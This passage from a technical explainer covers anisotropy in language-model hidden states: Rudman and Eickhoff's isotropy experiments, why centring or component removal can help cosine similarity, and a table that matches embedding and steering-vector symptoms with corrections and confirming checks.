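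The gains were small, about 0.35 points on average and at most 1.23, and Rudman and Eickhoff tuned settings that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have. The results are stronger evidence that anisotropy is harmless in these models than that increasing it is worthwhile. Rudman and Eickhoff also caution that fine-tuning changes a model rapidly, so encouraging isotropy throughout pre-training might have a different effect.

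Their definition of isotropy depends only on the covariance, so a shared offset doesn't affect it. They also tested a loss that penalises the average cosine between the hidden states in a batch. It moved the mean toward zero, mostly in a single coordinate, but left the last layer's IsoScore* at 0.007 or below. When they reversed the sign, so that training rewarded high cosines, the mean grew. This is direct evidence for the algebraic prediction for a plain cosine loss that pulls every text toward every other, but not for losses that pull only matching texts together.

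These findings are compatible with the benefits of centring or component removal. Rudman and Eickhoff trained models to be either more or less isotropic and measured their task performance, while Ono et al. and Parupudi left the models unchanged and corrected the vectors being compared. Such corrections can help because cosine similarity, unlike a model's later layers, can't learn to handle an outlier dimension.

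### Choosing a correction

The table matches each common symptom with the fault that most often seems to explain it. Different faults can produce the same symptom, so the last column gives a check to run before relying on the correction.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Correction | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated texts all have cosines near 1 | Shared offset | Centre on the mean over general text | Unrelated pairs average near 0 after centring, and related pairs still rank higher |
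| Similarity rankings look wrong even after centring | Outlier dimension | Standardise, or remove the top components | One coordinate holds much of the variance, and removing it improves agreement with human ratings |
| Scores get worse after whitening | Noise in low-variance directions | Add a larger constant to the variances, or remove top components instead | The loss shrinks steadily as the constant grows |
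| Steering vectors for unrelated concepts are nearly identical | One-class means that contain the offset | Subtract the mean over general text or other concepts | The vectors' cosines fall, and each promotes words specific to its concept |
| Vectors from separate samples disagree | Sampling noise, often from an outlier dimension | Use more texts or matched pairs | Agreement rises with the number of texts, and the disagreement lies mostly in a few coordinates |
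| A direction's score changes with text length | Massive activations in the pooled average | Leave out the tokens that have them | Leaving out the same number of random tokens doesn't help |
| A steering vector brings in a topic, format or answer letter | Skewed examples | Balance or match the examples, or subtract a labelled direction | The direction's score stays the same when only the topic, format or letter changes |
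| A direction detects a concept but steers weakly or backwards | Detection and control need different directions | Try a difference in means, or reverse the sign | Behaviour changes in the intended direction on new prompts, across several strengths |
| One threshold accepts very different shares of pairs in two models | Different ranges of cosines | Calibrate the scores with an increasing function | Precision at the threshold is similar on new pairs |
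| A cosine loss falls but behaviour doesn't improve | Growing offset | Centre the states and push non-matching pairs apart | Under the old loss, cosines between non-matching pairs rose as much as those between matching pairs |
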